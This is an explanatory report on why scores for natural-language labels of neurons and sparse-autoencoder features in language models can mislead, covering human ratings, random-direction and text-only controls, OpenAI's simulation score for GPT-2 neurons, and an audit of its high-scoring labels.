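# How scores for natural-language explanations of model internals can mislead

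## What an explanation score is meant to measure

An explanation score is a number that grades a written description of some part of a neural network. Researchers who study the internals of language models usually use a second language model to write these descriptions, and they produce too many to check by hand. Readers therefore rely on the score to decide which descriptions to trust, and researchers use average scores to argue that one method works better than another. How reliable the score is for these purposes depends on what a description has to do to score highly.

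### Neurons, features and their labels

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation per token. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high or, in some papers, whenever it is above zero. The target model is the model whose activations they are trying to explain.

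Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label one at a time. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in an account for general readers that each concept is spread over many neurons and that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, in effect a fixed weighting of many neurons, that researchers treat as a single meaningful unit.

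The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. The first layer turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, with every negative value set to zero. The second layer tries to rebuild the vector as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three such networks on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

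This procedure doesn't name the features, so an explainer, human or machine, has to look at the text on which a feature fires and write a label for it. One feature from the largest dictionary is labeled "the Golden Gate Bridge". Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 activating passages against the label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Passages with strong activations matched the label well, and those with weaker activations matched it less well.

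*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median passage on which the feature is active counts as irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scale. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little. The two positions are compatible. The label fits when the feature fires strongly but mostly misses at the feature's usual strengths, so it can score well or badly depending on which passages the scorer sees.

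### Three claims in one label

The explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a noun phrase, so a reader can take at least three claims from it, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim an explanation can make is that the unit is active on the inputs it describes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, state this more precisely as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that fit the description. Testing this requires passages that fit, passages that do not, and the unit's activations on both. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme. It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. But it did fire on a division by zero, so "typos in code" was too narrow, and Templeton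 and colleagues settled on "errors in code".

A stronger claim is that the unit causes the model to produce a given output. Templeton and colleagues note that their code feature fires on bugs, but that this does not show it affects what the model does, so they intervened on it. When they fixed the feature at three times its maximum while the model processed correct code, the model produced an error message. When they fixed it at minus five times its maximum and the code had a bug, the model predicted the result that correct code would have given. They also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum and asked the model about its physical form, and it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The LessWrong critic objects that this last intervention is so large that it again tests the label only at the extreme.

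Huang and colleagues use a more exact intervention that sets the unit only to values it really takes. Suppose a neuron has the label "years". While the model processes "The year after 2023 is", the researchers replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year for this task, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. A neuron that always fires on years can still fail this test, because the model may never use the information encoded there. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) think that an ideal explanation would cover both what activates a unit and what the unit does to the output, possibly in two separate texts.

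The most ambitious claim is that the model knows something or believes it to be true. Readers easily assume this when the label is "deception" or "awareness of being tested". Templeton and colleagues warn against this assumption, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The claim also arises with verbalizers, language models that receive an activation of the target model and describe it or answer questions about it. For example, a verbalizer might report that the target model knows which country a person named Alice comes from. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a report is privileged, meaning that it conveys something one can learn from the internals but not from the input or from ordinary prompting. Good evidence would come from facts that only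 one of the two models knows, because the verbalizer's answer would then show which model's knowledge it reflects. Belief requires further evidence, because a model can accurately represent a false sentence in its input without relying on it. One would also want to see the supposed belief shape the model's answers elsewhere.

### Faithful, plausible or known in advance

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of explanations that the literature often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. A label for a neuron or feature is faithful if it accurately describes the target model's internals. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend,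 along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's real reasons.

They also argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can only measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't measure its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

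Machine-written explanations can also score well because of the explainer prior. This prior is what the explainer, scorer or verbalizer would output from its own knowledge or the input text, without information from the target model's internals.

An invented label shows how the three come apart. Take a feature with the label "disputes over land".

- The label may be faithful. The feature fires on passages about contested fields and fences and on nothing else, and a scorer who predicts its activations on fresh text from the label gets them right.
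- It may be merely plausible. The feature really fires on the word "boundary", in cricket reports and geometry lessons too. The rater sees five of the strongest examples, which all happen to come from property cases, and gives the label full marks.
- The answer may come from the explainer prior. A verbalizer receives activations from a passage about two farmers in court over a hedge, and the question is which legal topic the target model has recognised. The verbalizer recovers "farmers", "hedge" and "court" from the activations and works out the topic for itself. The marker counts the answer as correct, whether or not the target model ever drew that conclusion.

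All three routes can end in the same number.

### Six animals and four formulas

Scoring the claim about firing means comparing the inputs on which the unit fires with the inputs that fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the common formulas with an imaginary neuron for pets. Its six input pictures show, in order, a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it fires on the first three.

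Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires. Recall is the share of inputs on which the unit fires that fit the label. "Animal" fits all six pictures, so it has a recall of 1, but the neuron fires on only three of them, so the label's precision is 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 because the neuron fires on both dogs, but its recall is 0.67 because the neuron also fires on the cat.

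Two other formulas combine these errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fire the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
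| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", while precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat". F1 and IoU both score "pet" above all three. They always rank labels in the same order, because F1 equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 formulas for biases of this kind.

Precision and recall can swap meanings between papers, because some authors treat the label as a prediction of the unit's firing, as this report does, while others treat the unit as a detector for the concept. Templeton and colleagues use different terms. Their specificity, whether the concept is present when the feature fires, is recall in the sense above, and their sensitivity, whether the feature fires when the concept is present, is precision. They measured specificity for the bridge feature on the roughly 1,000 passages. Sensitivity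 was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and they made only a basic check, finding that the feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

Researchers often use Pearson correlation when activations and predictions take a range of values rather than just yes or no, as in OpenAI's simulation score for GPT-2 neurons. The correlation is 1 when the predicted values increase exactly linearly with the real ones, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they decrease exactly linearly as the real ones increase.

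### Scoring without the internals

A scoring formula alone can't show whether a score came from a faithful description. For every method, it helps to ask how high the score could be if the explanation were written without access to the internals, or if the scorer didn't read the explanation. A control is an experiment that tests this by removing either the access or the explanation and scoring again.

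Such controls are modeled on work in image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, and for years researchers judged these maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this can badly mislead. An edge detector, which never uses the network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. They also replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the maps. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change even as the network lost everything it had learned. Simple gradient maps and GradCAM did change, so they passed the test.

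Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the signs of the values were scrambled. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some maps still looked sensible. They remark that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

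Three controls apply this idea to written explanations.

In the shuffled-explanation control, the researcher scores each description against a unit it wasn't written for. Huang and colleagues did this with 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The real pairs had a mean F1 of 0.56 and the random pairs 0.00, so on this measure the descriptions carry information about their neurons. When Huang and colleagues let a small trained classifier combine 16 neurons with similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73. With 16 randomly chosen neurons as the control, it still reached 0.69, so most of the score came from the classifier.

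A text-only baseline gives a model the input text and the question but no activations. Li and colleagues ran this check on Llama 3.1 8B with six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A verbalizer trained to read activations averaged 0.64, and so did the untrained model given only the text. A score of 0.64 on these questions is therefore no evidence of privileged access. The verbalizer may still have used the activations, since two systems can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

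The randomised-network test is carried over directly from Adebayo and colleagues. The researcher gives the target model random weights and reruns the whole procedure. An untrained network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the input, so descriptions can still match them. If the scores barely fall, they were not measuring what the trained model had learned.

Controls also have limits. Oikarinen and colleagues, who modelled their tests of scoring formulas on the saliency work, consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be reliable. Failing a test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the random-weights test depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed, as plain gradients did, on purpose-built tasks with several objects in each image. Jacovi and Goldberg object to declaring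 a method unfaithful because of one counter-example, since every explanation simplifies and a counter-example will always turn up. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. The margin between a score and its control is one rough way to measure that degree of faithfulness.

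## Human ratings of neuron and feature labels

The most obvious way to score a label is to ask people whether it fits. Oikarinen and colleagues describe what is perhaps the most common procedure:

1. Researchers run the target model on a large collection of texts or images and record the unit's activation on each one.
2. They sort the inputs by activation and keep only the highest, often ten or twenty.
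3. They show these inputs and the label to several raters, who say for each input whether the label describes it.
4. The score is the share of these inputs on which at least half of the raters say yes.

In a common variant, raters study the examples without a ready-made label, try to think of an explanation, and grade the unit on how well they succeed. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers judged whether 30 randomly chosen features per autoencoder had clear explanations. They looked at each feature's top 20 examples, some weaker ones and the words that the feature makes more likely. They admit that this relies heavily on subjective judgement and that raters might miss abstract features that are hard to spot.

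### Why labels that are too broad pass

Oikarinen and colleagues show that the four-step procedure measures only recall, the share of firing inputs that fit the label. Suppose a feature fires on 100 passages, all of which name French rivers, and the collection contains 4,900 other passages about geography. A rater shown the top 20 passages will approve all 20 whether the label is "geography" or "French rivers", so both labels get a perfect score. The precision of "geography" is only 0.02, because the feature fires on 100 of the 5,000 passages that fit, but the rater never sees the other 4,900.

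Even the recall is partial, since it covers only the strongest activations, the range in which the Golden Gate Bridge label fits best.

### The same neuron in four collections of text

A label can also fit the top examples perfectly and still be wrong because those examples all came from one dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The paper treats each number as the activation of one neuron in the final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly all asked about the meaning of a song. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club entering talks about a new stadium. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking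 a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase.

To test how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four collections (the three above and a random sample of Wikipedia). Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern they found. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether these were top examples or random ones. Some sets came from neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary weightings of all 768 neurons that nobody would expect to represent anything.

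| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The result for random directions is probably the more serious problem for human ratings, because raters found patterns in them as often as in neurons. A clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of meaning.

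The explanation is largely geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each of the four collections occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other, but which sentences these are depends on the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues also list annotator error as a cause.

Many directions in BERT seem to have a meaning that holds within one kind of text. In the novels, 27.0% of the neuron-word pairs examined showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The paper doesn't conclude that the directions are meaningless, but it advises testing every label on several datasets, which the standard procedure doesn't require.

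The experiment used whole-sentence vectors from one model and no sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so we can't assume the 82% figure holds for SAE features. But the experiment shows that ratings can't be interpreted without a control that uses random directions.

### Anthropic's 14-point rubric

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the best-known human study of SAE features, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted 4,096 features from a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest examples, where a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can look as if it responds to one. This time they divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them.

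One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, did the rating blind. For each unit he formed an interpretation from the examples and from the words that the unit makes more likely, and then gave points:

| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the tokens with high activation | 0–5 |
| Fit between the interpretation and the words made more likely | 0–3 |
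| If some of those words did not fit, whether their effects were clearly separate in size | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the one-point item doesn't apply when all the words fit. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues regard anything above 8 as quite interpretable, though they call this threshold very subjective.

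They claimed on this basis that features are much more interpretable than neurons and that the typical feature is quite interpretable in absolute terms. The comparison with neurons is convincing because the gap is very large, the same person rated both kinds of unit, and two automatic methods also favoured the features. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also rated features higher. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave random neurons an average of 32.6 and random SAE features 52.8. Features that belonged to a circuit, a group of units that together carry out a task, scored 62.3 in one case and 81.5 in another.

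The absolute claim is weaker. Six of the 14 points depend on how confident and specific the annotator's own interpretation is. The specificity points discourage vague labels like "geography", but no points depend on finding passages that fit the interpretation and checking whether the feature fires on them. Bricken and colleagues also left out 460 features that fired extremely rarely or never, about 11% of the total. Because there was only one annotator, agreement between annotators can't be measured.

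For a few features, Bricken and colleagues also checked whether the feature fires whenever the concept appears, using a rule that detects the concept automatically. One feature labelled "Hebrew" fires strongly on Hebrew text and makes Hebrew characters more likely, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.55 with a rule that detects Hebrew script. They suspect that some of the misses occur because a second feature handles part of the encoding of Hebrew characters. The feature does not fire on all Hebrew text, although a reader might assume so from the label.

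The rubric did well on the randomised-network test, for which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices. Some of the scrambled model's features scored 0, and the rest formed a cluster below the real model's features. They scored lower partly because they have no sensible effect on the model's output, and the rubric gives points for that. An automatic score based only on predicting activations gave the scrambled model's features the higher median. Many of those features fire on one particular token, which makes them easy to predict. A human rating may therefore be more reliable when it covers a feature's effects as well as what activates it.

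### Small differences between autoencoders

Later papers used human raters for the harder task of comparing different kinds of sparse autoencoder. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced a design that separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating how strong it is. This design rebuilds activations more accurately with the same number of active features. They wanted to know whether its features were as easy to understand.

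Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven raters judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The features came in random order, and with one partial exception the raters didn't know which autoencoder or layer they came from. Each rater looked for an explanation of the feature's activations, especially the highest ones, then answered "yes" (2), "maybe" (1) or "no" (0) to whether the feature was interpretable. The gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = .060). Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude only that the gated features are at least comparable, which is about the strongest conclusion the data support.

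The follow-up paper, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, which set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, 405 in all, this time with examples from the whole range of activations. The three types under comparison got similar ratings, but there were only 135 ratings per type. If about half of the features of each type got a "yes", the margin of error on that share would be around 8 percentage points, and larger for the difference between two types, so a modest real difference could easily have gone undetected.

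Human ratings on this scale are enough to distinguish features from neurons, but not to rank good autoencoders. Researchers have mostly used automatic scores for that, which can cover thousands of features. The automatic evaluation in *Jumping Ahead* covered 1,000 features for each of 154 autoencoders and showed a small advantage for JumpReLU autoencoders over gated ones.

### People and GPT-4 as writers of labels

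*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) compared labels written by GPT-4 and by people. GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and human contractors labelled some for comparison. OpenAI, where the work was done, reported that GPT-4's labels were worse than the humans' and that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly.

The result here was measured by the simulation score, which is how well a language model can predict a neuron's activations from the label. It shows which labels help a model make predictions, but it can't show that the score itself is right. OpenAI checked that separately with human judges. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that people tended to prefer the labels with higher scores, although GPT-4 was still worse than people at predicting activations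 from a label. However, asking people which label they prefer tests how plausible the labels are. GPT-4 wrote its labels from each neuron's 20 strongest examples, so it had no more chance than a rater of seeing where a broad label fails. Bills and colleagues noticed during the project that their explanations were often too broad.

Later comparisons are more favourable to machine-written labels. For *Open Source Automated Interpretability*, a project of the research group EleutherAI, one researcher labelled 35 SAE features of GPT-2 and language models labelled 350. EleutherAI concluded that the human and machine explanations were similar. Atkinson and Feucht also describe a study of MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on image networks. On artificial neurons with a known correct label, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to those written by people. The comparisons differ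 in the units, the writers and the judges, so they don't establish a trend. Still, human authorship alone no longer seems a good reason to trust a label more.

### Do people and automatic scorers agree?

Several recent papers use a small human study to justify an automatic score. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, three annotators did the same task as the model GPT-5-mini on 30 features, including 450 predictions each of whether a feature fires. The model's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time. That match rate is less impressive if the features are silent on most of the passages, because two judges who nearly always say "no" will nearly always agree. The correlation between the human and automatic scores, 0.74, is more informative, and it leaves almost half of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. Scores from GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 correlated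 more closely, above 0.81 for every method, so agreement between models can't substitute for agreement with people.

*From Input to Output* (2026) reports closer agreement. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 feature interpretations without seeing the system's scores or each other's. With both scales split at 4 points, one researcher agreed with the system on 38 of the 40 features and the other on 37. The paper correctly describes this as agreement about plausibility, since a scorer that imitates human ratings will also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

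Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, ran a more demanding study of two image-recognition networks, in which people judged inputs from the whole dataset. Raters only had to say whether a concept such as "lizard" was present in a picture, and the researchers computed the correlation between those answers and the neuron's activations. This method catches labels that are too broad as well as too narrow.

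It also exposes how unreliable raters are. Crowdworkers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time, even for clear concepts. If a concept appears in one of 1,000 pictures, a rater with that error rate would find about one real case and wrongly mark about 130 other pictures as showing the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues dealt with this by showing raters mainly the pictures that matter most for the correlation and by combining the ratings with estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. This cut the cost of scoring 1,000 neuron-label pairs from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

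The best of the five labeling methods reached an average correlation of only 0.19. Two methods that use language models to write detailed labels did no better than simpler ones, probably in part because they describe only the highest activations. Labels made from top examples can therefore be too narrow for the whole neuron, even though rating on top examples fails to catch labels that are too broad.

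Oikarinen and colleagues found that people ranked the methods in nearly the same order as an automatic score based on SigLIP, and took this as evidence that the score is reliable. For one network the order was identical. For the other, one of the language-model methods ranked fourth on the automatic score but second in the human ratings when SigLIP's estimates were left out of them. It ranked third when those estimates were included, but then the agreement is partly built in, because SigLIP contributes to both rankings.

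### Picking the intruder

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. A good reason for that view is that people can notice patterns nobody told a scorer to look for. For example, one feature in their study fired on some strings of base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but not on others, for no obvious reason. It responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and this clue helped show that the feature fired mainly on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. OpenAI's researchers also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain well.

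People may also recognise a pattern without being able to put it into words. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore introduces a test that needs no label. The rater sees five short passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the first four, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. The score is how often the rater picks the intruder, and guessing gives 20%.

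Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on mostly the same features, with a correlation of 0.84 between its accuracy and theirs. Human accuracy correlated less strongly with two automatic scores that do rely on written labels (0.69 and 0.50). Some of that gap may come from poor labels for features that people can understand, which is the problem Paulo and Belrose set out to avoid.

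But the test doesn't measure whether a particular label is right, since a feature may be easy to recognise and still have a bad description. The intruder is also usually about something else entirely, so a rough idea of the theme is enough to find it. With four passages on French rivers and one on baking, a rater who thinks "geography" will do as well as one who thinks "French rivers". The random directions in BERT would probably pass too, at least on their strongest examples from a single collection, since those examples resembled each other so closely.

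The intruder test also leaves out passages that should activate the feature but don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such passages by giving a language model 15 activating examples of a feature and having it write ten similar texts. Most features of Gemma 2 2B activated on most of the new texts. But of 1,347 features with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of them or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples. A feature can therefore miss most of the text that a person would group with its examples and still pass the intruder test, because the four passages it supplies plainly belong together.

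## OpenAI's simulation score for GPT-2 neurons

In May 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's labels for all the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to score each label. Most later automatic scores for neurons and features are either copies of this one or attempts to fix it.

### Explain, simulate, score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text, record each neuron's activation on every token, and keep the excerpts with the strongest activations.
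2. GPT-4, as the explainer, reads some of these excerpts as a list of tokens with an activation beside each, and writes a short label.
3. GPT-4, now as the simulator, gets the label and some new excerpts without their activations. It predicts an activation for every token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Published accounts differ on how many text excerpts the procedure used and how many the explainer saw. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which the explainer saw the top five. Atkinson and Feucht give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the procedure also sets negative activations to zero and rescales the others to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

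Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts for step 4 may contain no strong activation, which leaves little to predict. Atkinson and Feucht add that no short label could fit a neuron with several unrelated meanings, and that the researchers still wanted to know how well the method would work if that problem were solved. The researchers therefore also reported scores on a mix of random excerpts and the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, and these scores were higher than those on random text alone. The published score for each neuron uses ten excerpts, five of each kind.

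Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the exact formula. If a is the real activation of a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens in all ten excerpts, then

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

Chen recomputed the score for 400 of the neurons from GPT-4's stored predictions and got the published value every time. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so a simulator that predicts exactly half of every activation still scores 1. It depends mostly on the strongest activations, because each token's real and predicted activations are measured as distances from their averages and then multiplied together, so a few tokens at 10 outweigh a large number at 1.

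### The headline claim and its qualifications

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. It said this meant that, based on GPT-4's assessment, the labels account for most of each neuron's "top-activating behavior". The claim therefore covers only the strongest activations. OpenAI added that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

OpenAI also cautioned that a neuron may do something too complicated for a short phrase, or represent a concept that people have no word for. The labels describe only the text on which a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on full stops might be helping later layers predict a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the label would be the same. Because a label only describes a correlation, OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring one could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

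Typical scores were far below 0.8. Chen's 400 neurons averaged 0.160. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, who also describe an attempt to get higher scores by explaining directions in the layer's activations instead of single neurons. The researchers started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, and adjusted the direction so that its activations came closer to the simulated ones. They then repeated the labeling and adjustment. The final directions averaged 0.718. But this procedure adjusts each direction to fit its label, so a high score doesn't show that GPT-2 uses that direction.

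Other researchers soon repeated the headline claim without its qualifications. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, states that the high-scoring explanations account for most of the neurons' behaviour, without mentioning top activations. Lee and colleagues took high simulation scores as a sign that the explanations were "highly accurate". When they compared five ways of showing activations to the explainer, one of their tests was how closely each resulting explanation resembled the one OpenAI had published.

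Their conclusion doesn't depend entirely on that test. With the older GPT-3.5 as explainer, a simpler prompt showing the plain text and a list of the most active tokens also did better in simulation, in blind ratings by five of the researchers, and on artificial neurons with known answers, though the last result was borderline significant. With GPT-4 as explainer, the prompts performed similarly.

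In the same study, simulation scores and human ratings diverged widely. For neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, the raters gave GPT-4's labels an average of 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5. Simulation scores for neurons chosen in the same way averaged only about 0.22. Some of this gap must come from the simulator. Lee and colleagues had to use a GPT-3.5 model because the method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which outside researchers couldn't get for GPT-4. The raters also had an easier task, because they could see a neuron's activations and only had to judge whether the label fit, while the simulator had to predict the activations from the label.

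### An audit of 300 high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues drew their 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 in the published data that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They built two sets of test sentences for each label.

The first set measured precision. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each one, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on that word or phrase. The second set measured recall. The researchers searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 classified each one by whether it fit the label. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, which language models handle poorly because they process whole tokens, so the researchers used a simple program for those labels. They also removed ambiguous sentences.

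Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, so the neurons failed to fire on more than a third of the words that fit their labels, and half of what they fired on did not fit. The mean F1 of 0.56 is well above the 0.00 for random pairs, but the labels are much less informative than one would expect from a score of 0.8 or more. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

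Three of the published examples show both kinds of error:

| Label | Neuron fired, as expected | Neuron stayed silent, although the label fits | Neuron fired, although the label doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | "revamp" |
| reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | "doorknob" |
| color-related words | "violet" | "magenta" | a sentence about opening a bakery |

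Some errors had a pattern that the explainer had missed. One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when the word "on" came before them, and the days it missed had no "on" before them. It seems to have responded to a type of phrase that often contains a weekday. Another neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues took sentences that fit this label and swapped each adjective for its opposite, so that a "negligible impact" became a "drastic impact". The neuron fired about as strongly on the opposites. They found at least six such cases among 100 labels they inspected by hand. Most of the unexpected activations, though, were on words that were unrelated to the label but shared some other theme, as one would expect of a neuron with several meanings.

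The correlation between a label's F1 and its original score was −0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 300 labels. All 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range will usually be weaker than one across the full range. The audit therefore can't show whether a label scoring 0.8 is better than one scoring 0.2. It does suggest that among the best-scoring labels, a higher score is no reason to trust a label more. A second part of the audit, on whether the neurons influence GPT-2's output, had even less favourable results.

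### How a half-wrong label gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use a hypothetical neuron to explain the gap between the two measures. The neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a tester tries both years equally often, the label has a precision of 0.5.

In the simulation test, the five top excerpts all contain "2000", since that is how they were selected. The simulator predicts a high activation there and is right. The mistake can come to light only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

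1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

for small p. Suppose that one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001. The test then has about a 0.5% chance of catching the error, and otherwise the label can get a perfect score.

The score drops only slightly even when the test does reveal the error. Suppose that each excerpt has 64 tokens, that the neuron fires at 10 on one token in each of the top five excerpts, and that the simulator predicts 10 for every "2000" and "2001". If one random excerpt contains "2001", the correlation falls from 1 to 0.91. Three of the five random excerpts would have to contain it for the score to fall below 0.8.

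The argument leaves out that texts mentioning 2000 often mention 2001 as well, so a top excerpt may include 2001 by chance and expose the error. The test is therefore somewhat better than the formula suggests at catching mistakes about words that tend to occur together, but not at catching labels that wrongly cover rare and unrelated words.

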